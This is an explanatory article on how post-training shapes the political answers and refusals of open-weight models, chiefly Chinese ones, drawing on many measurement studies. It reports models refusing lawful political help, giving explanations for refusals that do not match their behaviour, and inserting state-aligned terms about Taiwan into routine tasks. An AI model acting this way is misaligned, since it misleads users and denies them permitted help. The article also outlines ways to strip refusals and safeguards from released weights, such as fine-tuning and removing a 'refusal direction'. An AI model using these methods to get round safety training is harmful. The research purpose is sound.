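# How post-training changes the political and safety behaviour of open-weight models

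## What is post-training, and what can others redo once the weights are public?

An open-weight model is a language model whose developer has published its trained parameters, called weights, for others to download. Anyone with enough computing power can run the model privately or train it further to change how it answers. Post-training is the part of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It shapes what the assistant declines to discuss and which account of a disputed event it gives. Retraining is further post-training of published weights by someone other than the original developer, and it produces a derivative model.

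Most retraining has little to do with politics. A company may want a model that knows its product catalogue, and Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main website for sharing models, notes that open weights let governments and public institutions tune a system on local data under their own laws. But people now usually start from a Chinese model, and Chinese models often carry recognisable political training. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open models and found that 70% of new derivatives in February 2026 were built on Chinese ones, up from 10% in November 2023. It identified parent models from uploaders' tags, and excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads and files that merely repackage a model for home computers. The Decoder reported that a Stanford analysis put the share at 63% in September 2025, so the result does not seem to depend on one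 method. The figure is a share of uploads, so it does not measure how much people use these derivatives or how many of them answer political questions differently from their parents.

### Weights and the base model

A language model is a long calculation that takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a probability for every possible next token. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation to build up a reply. The weights are the numbers inside the calculation that determine how much each intermediate result counts. A mid-sized model has about 32 billion weights, which at two bytes each fill 64 gigabytes and fit on a laptop's disk. Any position on Taiwan in the model's replies results from billions of multiplications taken together and isn't written on any one line of that file.

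The weights start out random. Developers feed in text, compare the model's probabilities for the next token with the actual one, and adjust the weights slightly to make that token more likely. After trillions of repetitions they have a base model, which continues text fluently but has not been trained as an assistant.

Few developers show the whole path to a finished product. One exception is the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit that published the data and intermediate versions of its models along with the final weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter base model trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and other text, and then on a much smaller amount of selected material. That material deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. The term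 "base model" is therefore slightly imprecise, because the model may already have been trained on some assistant-like text. Base models are not politically neutral either. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) argues that there is no value-neutral starting point to recover, because the original text has its own norms, gaps and sampling biases.

### One prompt through the stages

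Suppose someone asks a model, "What happened in Beijing on the night of 3 June 1989, and was the government right to act?" The Chinese government's account of how the army ended the Tiananmen protests conflicts with those of witnesses and foreign historians.

A base model may not answer the question at all. The question could come from an exam paper, so a likely continuation is another exam question. It could also open a forum thread, so an argument might follow. On other runs, the model may produce an encyclopedia-style paragraph or a passage that reads like an official statement. The training text contains all these kinds of writing, and the model assigns each some probability.

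The first stage of post-training is usually supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Developers collect example prompts with the answers they want and train the model to imitate those answers. The training works much as before, except that the model now learns to predict the next token of the example answer. The most visible change is that the model replies to the question and stops when it has finished. What happens to the political content depends on the examples. If none of them touches on Chinese politics, the model will probably give whatever answer its original training text makes most likely, in its new, helpful manner. If a few hundred show an assistant politely declining such questions, the model will probably decline a question about 1989 too, even if none of the examples mentions that year. Such an answer is called a refusal. Examples that repeat the government's version as fact would instead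 teach the model to give a state-aligned answer, meaning one that adopts a government's account.

Preference optimisation, which trains the model on comparisons or scores, usually comes next. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the developer takes two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and adjusts the weights to raise that answer's probability relative to the other's. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to a prompt, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

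Suppose that after SFT the model gives a factual account of the crackdown in six runs out of ten and the official version in the other four. If the people comparing answers always mark the official version as better, training might bring the factual account down to one run in ten. If they always preferred the factual account, the same method could just as easily make it more common. GRPO can strengthen an answer only if the model already produces it at least occasionally. Many training runs that use scores involve no political judgement. Part of Olmo 3's post-training, for example, rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems, and could change the reply about Beijing only as a side effect.

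According to Lin, SFT and preference training change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it is a misconception that post-training only adds a surface layer to a neutral model. The model's political behaviour is not stored separately and can't be deleted on its own, but further training can change it by changing those weights again.

### What stays behind on the company's servers

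Most people use a model through a website or an app, where the weights are only one component. The company typically adds hidden instructions to the start of every conversation. It may also run filters, which are separate programs that check the user's prompt, the model's answer or both. The instructions and filters are not part of the weights, so a download may not include them.

The Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 is subject to both filters and post-training. Lin explains that in the official app, filters on the company's servers check prompts and answers and can interrupt or overwrite a reply about the 1989 protests or the status of Taiwan. A user might see a paragraph start to appear and then vanish. Running a downloaded copy of R1 on your own machine avoids the filters but not the post-training, so the model can still refuse the question or give the party line.

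A test of the app therefore measures the combined effect of weights and filters, and cannot by itself show what someone retraining the model would have to change. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, similarly distinguishes some political discipline built into Chinese models' weights at release from the well-developed censorship and monitoring rules that also apply to AI services hosted inside China. The most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, so many users will use them through another company's servers, and that company may add its own instructions and filters.

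The same division weakens safety measures. The UK AI Security Institute points out that the developer of a closed model can put content filters around it and decide who gets access. A developer that publishes weights gives up that control over every copy and cannot recall any of them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight AI, warns that users can get past the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning.

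### What an outsider can do with the weights

**Full fine-tuning**, the most thorough way to alter a released assistant, continues the training and can change every weight. A narrow change of behaviour may take only hundreds or thousands of examples, while a broad change of manner takes far more. Memory is usually the obstacle. Running a model takes about two bytes per weight. Conventional training takes roughly 16, because the computer must also store a correction for each weight and some running averages of past corrections. A model with 32 billion weights therefore needs about 512 gigabytes, or seven data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes each, before counting the space that the training text takes up. A company can rent a suitable server by the hour, but a hobbyist with one graphics card cannot fully fine-tune a model of this size.

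**Low-rank adaptation**, or LoRA, avoids most of this by leaving the original weights unchanged. A model's weights are stored in large tables, and one with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA freezes that table and trains two thin ones, for instance 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. The software multiplies the thin tables together to get a correction of the same shape as the original table, then adds the correction to the original. The thin tables hold only 131,072 numbers in total, less than 1% as many as the original.

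Only the small tables need extra training memory, so most of the memory goes to holding the frozen model, which takes 64 gigabytes in this example, or about 16 if the user compresses each weight to half a byte. That is small enough for a single good processor. The method can use the same examples as full fine-tuning, and it works with both SFT and preference optimisation. The add-on, called an adapter, is a small file that its maker can share separately or merge into the weights. As long as it stays separate, removing it restores the original model exactly, including its political answers. However, two thin tables cannot express every change that full fine-tuning could make.

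A third approach requires no example answers and can be done on the same hardware that runs the model. As a model processes a prompt, each layer passes a list of several thousand numbers, called **activations**, to the next. A researcher can run a few hundred prompts that the model refuses and a few hundred similar ones that it answers, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The difference often works as a "refusal direction". Removing the activations' component along this direction while the model runs tends to make it refuse less, and the researcher can also build the change into the weights permanently.

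This kind of editing can strengthen or weaken a behaviour, but it doesn't teach the model facts. If a model never learned a reliable account of June 1989, removing its refusals may only produce a confident wrong answer. Lin summarises related work on R1, in which research groups look for the weights most closely associated with censorship and remove them. The groups report that the edited models answer sensitive questions without refusing and keep most of their benchmark performance.

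The last option is to discard the developer's post-training and **start again from the base model**. This is possible only if the developer has released the base model, and some do not. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B, a widely used model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has no public base version. The retrainer also has much more work to do, because they have to teach the model everything an assistant does, not only how to discuss Beijing.

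*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter foundation took 1.12 million processor-hours, while the final post-training runs for the ordinary chat version took only 7,128. At the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume, that is about $2.2 million against $14,000. This slightly understates post-training's share of the cost, because the foundation figure includes a first round of SFT on reasoning examples. One such run used 256 processors for 36 hours, and adding it brings the chat version's post-training to roughly $33,000. A version that reasons at length before answering took far more post-training, at 96,561 processor-hours on top of the shared foundation.

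Those figures cover only the runs that worked. Morrison and colleagues found that in every post-training stage of Olmo 3, more than 91% of the computing went to experiments and failed attempts, or at least ten hours of trials for each hour of the final run. An outsider who copies a published recipe can skip many of those trials, but one who wants to give the model a new political character has no such recipe and will probably have to run some trials of their own.

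Descriptions of retrained models often leave unclear which of these methods someone used. The term "preference training" is especially ambiguous. Strictly, it means training on comparisons or scores, as in DPO and GRPO, but it is also used loosely for any training meant to make a model answer as its maker would prefer, including plain SFT. Many public retrainings used SFT alone. For example, Lin describes groups that fine-tuned R1 to imitate factual answers to questions it had previously suppressed. This training showed the model the new answers but didn't mark the old ones as worse. A preference method would have compared the two and directly made the old answers less likely. Evidence about one method may therefore not hold for the other, even when both are called preference training.

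## How do open-weight models answer political questions as released, and how is this measured?

The most visible political behaviour in Chinese models is refusal, but many of the answers they do give also lack an independent account of the subject. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) describes several kinds. One model, asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, replied that no official information in China identified him as an activist and that everyone should obey the law. Another said that China manages the internet "in accordance with the law" when asked about internet censorship, and left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. A third described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. The last answer may come from ignorance,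 since models also invent facts about people who rarely appear in their training text.

A model deflects when it offers something close to what was requested, such as directions to an official complaints office, without answering or openly refusing. A state-aligned answer, such as one that calls Taiwan an inalienable part of China, does respond to the question and can be long and fluent, so a program that searches for apologies to detect refusals will count it as normal.

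### The Chinese rules

Article 4 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values". It also prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. An accurate account of the June 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown could count as harming the nation's image.

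Article 2 limits the Measures to services offered to the public in mainland China, and exempts companies and researchers who develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. It's therefore unclear whether the Measures regulate posting weights for foreign developers at all. The restrictions probably reach foreign users because companies publish much the same models that they serve at home. Article 14 also makes this more likely, because it requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it and correct the problem with measures such as further training, which changes the weights.

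A national standard in force since November 2025 sets pass marks for these duties. Under the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a model should refuse at least 95% of test questions that call for a refusal, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer, which has to include questions about China's system, image and history. At least 90% of sampled answers must be free of listed risks, such as harming the national image, and this applies to the model's output before any further processing. A developer therefore can't pass by refusing every question about China or by relying only on filters. Training the model to give the official account would satisfy all the requirements. The standard's translators at Georgetown University think it unclear how enforceable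 its stricter measures are, so the pass marks are better evidence of what regulators want than of what every company does.

### Which requests models refuse

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times each. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that Chinese censors had removed from social media. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

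Besides regulation, censored training data could explain the difference. Chinese text on the internet has been through decades of censorship, so a model trained on it might lack relevant information. If that were the whole explanation, the Chinese models should do much better in English, but Pan and Xu found that the language of the question mattered less than where the developer was based. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, which counts against a general lack of ability. ChatGLM, which refused least often among the Chinese models, came out before the Interim Measures took effect, although its academic origins might also explain its low refusal rate. The study is observational and can't prove that regulation caused the difference. Three of its four Chinese models also date from 2023, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones.

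A refusal rate doesn't show what about a request leads a model to refuse. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' refusals follow a pattern found in research on Chinese social media, where censors often tolerate harsh criticism but remove posts that could bring people together to act. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity. Each request asked for help either expressing an opinion or organising people, and either supported or opposed the government. Each had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the city names and the word for the government.

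Share of English-language requests refused, from Liu and colleagues:

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The requests are otherwise identical, so general caution can't explain the difference between the columns. Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but pointed the user to official channels for one in China.

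The Chinese models also refused 59.7% of requests to organise people, against 32.6% of requests to express an opinion. They refused to help mobilise people in support of the government more often (53.7%) than they refused to help with criticism that didn't involve organising anyone (41.7%). When the activity wasn't political, organising raised the refusal rate by only about eight points. Still, 41.7% is a lot of refusals for criticism alone, and more than the social media research would predict. Three of the four models correctly labelled such criticism as non-mobilising about 95% of the time when asked to classify it, so they seem able to draw the distinction but don't apply it when deciding whether to help.

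The same study shows that simple comparisons between countries can be fragile. On a separate set of harmful requests, the gap between Chinese and American models' refusal rates was 18.4 points larger for political requests than for non-political ones. With only eight models, a difference that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.243), and it disappeared when Liu and colleagues dropped two of the American models. The result from changing only the place name is much stronger evidence.

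### Answers that repeat the official position

Asking a model for help with a petition tests something different from asking it about history. The most current survey of answers to questions of the second kind is *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), from Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. Ozerov put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to more than 25 models from China, the United States and elsewhere, and let them answer freely. An answer has a "pro-China lean" if it agrees with official positions, portrays the Chinese government positively from a Western liberal-democratic perspective, or sides with government authority on a question of values. Scores run from −1 to +1.

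Some Chinese models criticised China quite bluntly. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes" and cited extensive documentation by the United Nations and others. Some non-Chinese models occasionally repeated Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's latest model still refused many political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely did, and often endorsed the official position instead. We would expect this pattern if developers were trying to meet the 2025 standard, but the survey can't show their reasons.

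NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested public chatbots and got results that seem to conflict with this. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false pro-China claims 53% of the time, against 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots declined to respond. The companies' filters on these public chatbots may account for some of those refusals.

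Political content also appears in tasks that aren't about politics. Ozerov found that in routine work, some models, including OpenAI's most recent image model, inserted official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. A user who asks for a list of sales regions may not think to check for this. However, Chinese models typically refused less and showed less pro-China lean when Ozerov ran them inside software for coding agents. Some retrained versions of Alibaba's Qwen models also showed less of this lean, though it could still appear.

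### Language and stated location

Most models in the Vals survey, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. The differences were much larger for Chinese models. Answers in Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, were slightly less favourable than those in Simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland.

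Ozerov suspected that models use the language as a clue to who is asking. To test this, he added an instruction stating that the model was running inside a company in a particular country. Some models then answered more favourably to China when the company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States. Since the weights were the same in both cases, no single score can describe a model's political behaviour.

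It is less clear whether language or the developer's country matters more. Pan and Xu found that the country mattered more for refusals. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) used 36,000 realistic prompts on 60 issues and found that language had the larger effect on issues related to China, while the developer's country had the larger effect on American ones. These findings could both be true if developers train models to refuse firmly in any language, while the slant of the remaining answers depends more on the language of the training text.

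A much smaller test points the other way. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in English and Traditional Chinese. DeepSeek Chat passed five in Chinese but only one in English. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, suggests that developers may have deliberately tuned English answers to spread propaganda abroad, but acknowledges that this is speculative. The evidence for this explanation is thin. Only three of the six Chinese models did worse in English, two of them by a single question, and MiniMax M2 did better. DeepSeek's gap is only four questions, and although Ko reports it as statistically significant (p = 0.046), an exact version of the same test gives p = 0.125. The Traditional script may also have suggested that the user was Taiwanese, which would make the Chinese answers friendlier to Taiwan without any plan to influence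 English speakers.

### What the tests can miss

**Counting refusals** misses every state-aligned answer, and often deflections too. Pan and Xu searched for phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot" in replies of up to 100 characters. This method agreed with human and model judgements more than 90% of the time, but it would miss a long, polite change of subject. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, deflections made up 23% of the Chinese models' political answers, compared with 2% in English. Counting only explicit refusals would have made the models look considerably more helpful in Chinese than they were.

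Surveys that score the content of answers need a rule for scoring refusals. Ozerov's charts let the reader count a refusal as 0, count it as +1 or exclude it. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions and refuses 50, gives 30 pro-China answers (+1 each) and gives 20 critical ones (−1 each). Its average is 0.1 if refusals count as 0, 0.2 if they are excluded and 0.6 if they count as +1. The same responses can therefore make the model look nearly neutral or strongly pro-China, depending on the rule. The choice matters most for models that refuse often, such as DeepSeek's.

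**Forcing a choice** makes scoring easy, but it may create an opinion that the model wouldn't otherwise express. Asked freely whether Taiwan is part of China, a model might only describe the competing claims. If it has to answer yes or no, a slight tendency looks the same as a strong one. Ozerov found that yes/no formats changed results, sometimes substantially, and that models reasoned much more often about what answer the test expected. Forced choices are still worth testing if the model will sort documents or make automated decisions, because it will have to choose in those uses too.

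**Keyword scoring** can treat reporting a position as adopting it. Ko's rules fail any answer containing certain phrases, including "One China principle" and "inalienable part", so a model that accurately attributes those words to Beijing would fail along with one that endorses them. An answer must also acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and self-governance to pass, so a neutral description of the dispute might not pass. Some Western models lost points in Chinese because they more often introduced "the perspective of the People's Republic of China". This is a real difference between languages, but it doesn't necessarily make the answers state-aligned.

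**Judge models** avoid some of these mistakes because they can read the whole answer, but they often disagree. Liu and colleagues' automated coding of refusals agreed almost completely with human coders (a kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance). Accuracy is harder to grade, and Pan and Xu's automated judgements of it matched human ones 83% of the time. These errors do little harm if they fall evenly across models, but they could produce a false difference between models if the judge consistently misreads one model's style.

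Changing the judge can shift an individual model's score even when the average across models is stable. SpeechMap, an open project that asks models to write contentious speech and sorts the replies into complete, evasive and denied, replaced GPT-4o with Grok-4.1-fast as its judge and regraded 569,000 replies from 269 models. About 5% of the judgements changed, mostly into or out of the "evasive" category. The overall share of complete answers barely moved, but the share for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini rose from 53.7% to 64.3%, and the share for Google's Gemma 3 27B fell from 82.5% to 74.6%.

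Even a perfect judge can't tell which part of a service produced a refusal. Liu and colleagues counted blocks by the provider's platform as refusals, and Ko received server errors from Qwen3 Max on some Taiwan questions. Neither would necessarily happen with a downloaded copy. The bottom row of Liu and colleagues' table, which averages two small models, also shows a gap between China and elsewhere. But because one model is American and the other Chinese, the average gives only a rough idea of what Chinese weights do without a provider's filters.

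### Western models under the same tests

American models also refuse more often when a request concerns China. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, these models refused 22.9% of requests set in China and none of the same requests set in a foreign democracy. That comparison can't show whether the trigger is China in particular or authoritarian states in general.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) suggests that the pattern extends beyond China. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14% of requests about permissive ones. The average includes models from the Chinese company DeepSeek as well as from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI,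 but the pattern also appears in individual American models. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles III, but not one against Xi Jinping, the Thai king or the Saudi crown prince.

Some models refused a request, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, then criticised Trump without mentioning that policy. The Oversight Board warns that such explanations are unreliable evidence of why a model behaved as it did. The same caution applies to Chinese models that appear to reveal their own instructions. CEIAS, a think tank that studies Asia, describes an investigation in which Qwen3 produced rules for questions about China such as "Avoid any negative or critical statements". For the United States, Kenya and Belgium, the rules became "neutral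 and objective". This result is worth investigating further, but the model may have made the rules up to fit the request.

Similar behaviour may have different causes. When models advised against protesting in repressive countries, they tended to mention legal and physical danger instead of praising the government, which could be ordinary caution about the user's safety. But someone in exile, or in Australia, where the Board sent its queries from, still gets less help against a dictator than against a democratic leader. The Board used few prompts and couldn't determine whether training text, safety training or deliberate restrictions were responsible.

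Western models' answers also shift with language. Fortune (2026) describes research in which judges compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. They rated Claude Sonnet's Chinese answer as more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions 68.8% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The study tested Claude 3 models and used another Claude model as the judge, according to *Model Audit*, a follow-up to that research. The follow-up uses six judges from five developers, translates the answers so each judge can compare them in one language, and shuffles their order.

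Studies usually find that models lean left on ordinary left-right politics. In a 2026 comparison of 43 models from the United States, Europe, China and the Middle East, summarised by Ko, Peng and colleagues found that most were centre-left or left. Neither a model's size nor whether its weights were open predicted its position well. Researchers have to choose the midpoint of such a scale, just as Ozerov had to choose what counts as pro-China, and a score of zero doesn't show that an answer is accurate. An answer crediting the Chinese government with reducing extreme poverty could be correct and still count as pro-China.

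## Do political leanings come from the original text or from post-training?

A finished assistant has been through both pretraining and post-training, so testing it can't show which one produced its political answers. The source affects how easily those answers can be changed, because an outsider can redo post-training for thousands of dollars but can hardly replace the trillions of tokens that the base model learned from. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's home region affects its choice of training text, the languages it supports and its moderation policies, so comparing Chinese and American products doesn't separate these influences.

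### The older view

For years, most researchers assumed that a model's bias came from its pretraining text. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) gave this view experimental support in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They measured political leaning with the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives an economic score and a social score, each between −10 and 10. They continued training two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning material, each from news sites and from Reddit.

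Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts, but most shifts were much smaller. News text moved RoBERTa's social score by 0.64 on average, and Feng and colleagues concluded that a model's initial leaning is hard to alter this way.

The experiment shows that training text can shift a model's political leanings. But neither RoBERTa nor GPT-2 had been post-trained to act as an assistant, so it doesn't compare the effect of text with that of post-training. Feng and colleagues suggested that training on human feedback might partly explain why GPT-3 and later models were less socially conservative than older ones.

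### Seven models before and after post-training

A more direct approach is to give the same test to a base model and to the assistant its developer made from it. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, did this for seven pairs of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Three pairs came from Western companies (Meta, Google and Mistral) and four from Chinese ones (Alibaba, Baichuan, Zhipu and 01.AI).

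The researchers wrote 79 short scenarios about disputes between two countries, with blanks for the names. In one, a military aircraft strays into another country's airspace and is shot down, and the two governments disagree about whether the intrusion was deliberate. They filled the blanks with 28 pairs drawn from eight countries, asked the model which country had acted more justifiably, A or B, and recorded the probability it assigned to each letter.

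The score is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of picking China divided by the probability of picking the other country. A score of 0 means even odds, a positive score means the model favours China, and each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Suppose a model picks China over Japan with probability 0.8 when the stray aircraft is Chinese and 0.4 when it is Japanese. The log-odds are +1.39 and −0.41, which average to +0.49, or about 1.6 to 1 in China's favour. Averaging the two versions cancels out any habit of choosing the letter A and any general sympathy for intruders or defenders.

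Bladon and Bent also asked the models which country had acted *less* justifiably. A model that favours China should then choose the other country. If it chooses China both times, it is probably reacting to the wording. They kept the 31 scenarios in which the choice reversed in at least 70% of the combinations of model and language. Lowering the threshold to 50% keeps 75 scenarios and does not change the direction of the results.

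Scores for the four Chinese pairs, tested in English, from Bladon and Bent:

| Model | Base | Chat version | Change | Odds after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 | 18 to 1 for China |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 | 1.2 to 1 for China |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 | 1.1 to 1 against |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 | 2.1 to 1 against |

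Qwen's base model is statistically indistinguishable from neutral. If Chinese training text were enough to produce pro-China answers, the base should already give them. The chat version's score of +2.91 corresponds to odds of about 18 to 1, because e^2.91 ≈ 18. The change is 2.91 − (−0.15) = 3.06, and e^3.06 ≈ 21, so post-training multiplied the odds by about 21. (The paper's abstract describes an 18-fold shift, but 18 to 1 is where the chat model ends up.)

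All three Western models moved away from China, by between 0.72 and 2.04 points. Six of the seven families, all except Yi, therefore shifted towards their maker's side. But this score only measures favour towards China, so a Western model that moved away from China does not necessarily favour its maker's country. Mistral's chat model, whose maker is French, scored −1.46 on France when asked in English and favoured France only when asked in French.

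Qwen's preference depended heavily on the opponent. Its score was +4.34 against the United States, or about 77 to 1, but only +0.78 against Indonesia, or about 2 to 1. The subject of the dispute made almost no difference to the average score, which was +3.10 for politically charged subjects such as sovereignty and nuclear programmes and +3.09 for routine ones such as fishing grounds or trade.

The preference also extended to invented countries. Qwen rated "Zhaodong", a Chinese-sounding name, highest and "Bretherland", an English-sounding one, lowest, so it can't just have been repeating training text about China's conduct. Telling Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible reduced its odds on the "more justifiably" question from about 22 to 1 to about 4 to 1.

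### How far the result can be trusted

Of the four Chinese models, only Qwen ends up clearly pro-China. Baichuan's final score is too close to zero to distinguish from neutral, and the other two end slightly or moderately against China. The evidence for a general tendency to favour the maker's side is also weak. If each of the seven families were equally likely to move either way, there would be a 12.5% chance that at least six moved in the same direction (two-sided p = 0.125). A test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032, but it still rests on seven observations.

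One of those seven, GLM, is questionable. Its published base model had unusually strong preferences among countries, and post-training weakened them, whereas it strengthened them in every other family. Bladon and Bent suspect that the base model had already been trained on some instructions. Without GLM, the count falls to five of six, and a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance 22% of the time.

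The size of the preference also depends on how the model has to answer. In a second test, the chat models could write a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing. Qwen's score fell from +2.91 (about 18 to 1 in favour of China) to +0.84 (about 2.3 to 1), and its choices were almost evenly split because it tended to pick whichever country was labelled B. GLM went from nearly neutral to −2.47, or about 12 to 1 against China. For six of the seven models, the score had the same sign in both tests. The 18 to 1 ratio describes Qwen's first-token probabilities, not how often a user would see it side with China.

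The most serious doubt is whether a base model's neutral score means that it has no preference or that the test doesn't draw one out. Mistral's base model put only 0.04% of its probability on the letters A and B, so its score is very weak evidence either way. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) found the same problem in base versions of Llama and OLMo, which didn't answer "yes" or "no" when asked directly. Adding worked examples to the prompt let the researchers compare the base and instruction-tuned versions. They found that instruction tuning had a small or moderate effect on most questions but reversed the leaning on a few.

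Qwen's base model put nearly all its probability on A or B, but it could have learned from the format that a letter should come next without using the scenario to decide which one. Its choices would then look neutral whatever associations it had absorbed. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that post-training may have made the test sensitive to an existing preference. They think the Qwen result suggests a new preference instead, which seems right, but this is only one model family.

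The title of their paper claims more than the experiment shows. Post-training also uses data, and the study can't show whether anyone at Alibaba intended the result. Training a model to be helpful or to refuse less could have changed its preferences among countries as a side effect. The companies don't publish enough detail to establish whether the change was deliberate, or whether SFT or preference optimisation caused it.

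### State media in the training text

There is also good evidence that the original text matters. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, a large public collection of training text, for passages that shared distinctive five-word sequences with media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, which is only 1.64% of the Chinese total but about 41 times the match rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Much of this material doesn't come directly from official outlets. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, said in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that the same phrasing moves through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages until it looks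 like part of the general information environment.

Waight and colleagues tested whether state-coordinated media changes a model's answers by training Meta's Llama-2-13b further on it. After as few as 6,400 documents, the retrained model gave the more pro-government answer in nearly 80% of comparisons with the original when prompted in Chinese. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with similar writing systems. Other Chinese text had less effect, according to Princeton SPIA, so additional Chinese text alone doesn't explain the result.

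This experiment tests causation, so it provides stronger evidence that state media in training text can shift a model than any comparison of finished products does. However, the researchers concentrated this text at the end of the model's training. A developer who trains on a web collection mixes such text with an enormous amount of other material, and then adds post-training. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of any released model's behaviour state media explains.

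In the other parts of the study, which tested commercial models, human annotators also found answers more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries, models gave more pro-government answers in the local language where the press was less free. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, reports that the researchers attribute this to how the models are trained and not to direct manipulation. That seems plausible for American companies, which have no obvious reason to favour 37 governments. But these models had also been post-trained, so the audits can't show whether the effect came from the original text or from post-training.

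### Other political and social values

Bladon and Bent suggest testing a model whose developer has released every stage. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, did so with the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, though they tested ordinary left-right issues rather than views on rival countries. They used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, on subjects such as childcare, migration and the environment, and presented each one to the model in 72 ways.

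The base model already leaned in the same direction as the later versions, though it answered less consistently and had no statistically clear position on two of the eight policy areas. Post-training mostly strengthened these existing leanings. Similarly, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in the main collection used for the base model. The ratio was 6.3 to 1 in the SFT examples and 4.5 to 1 in the preference data, although a smaller share of those examples was political.

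Ceron and colleagues also found that the positions in the data closely matched the model's, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.96 across the eight areas. They conclude that pretraining had already established the match. The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because every collection leaned the same way on every issue, so a model's answers would correlate strongly with almost any of them, including ones it had never been trained on. The base model's answers are stronger evidence, and they show a political leaning before post-training, though only in one model family and in English.

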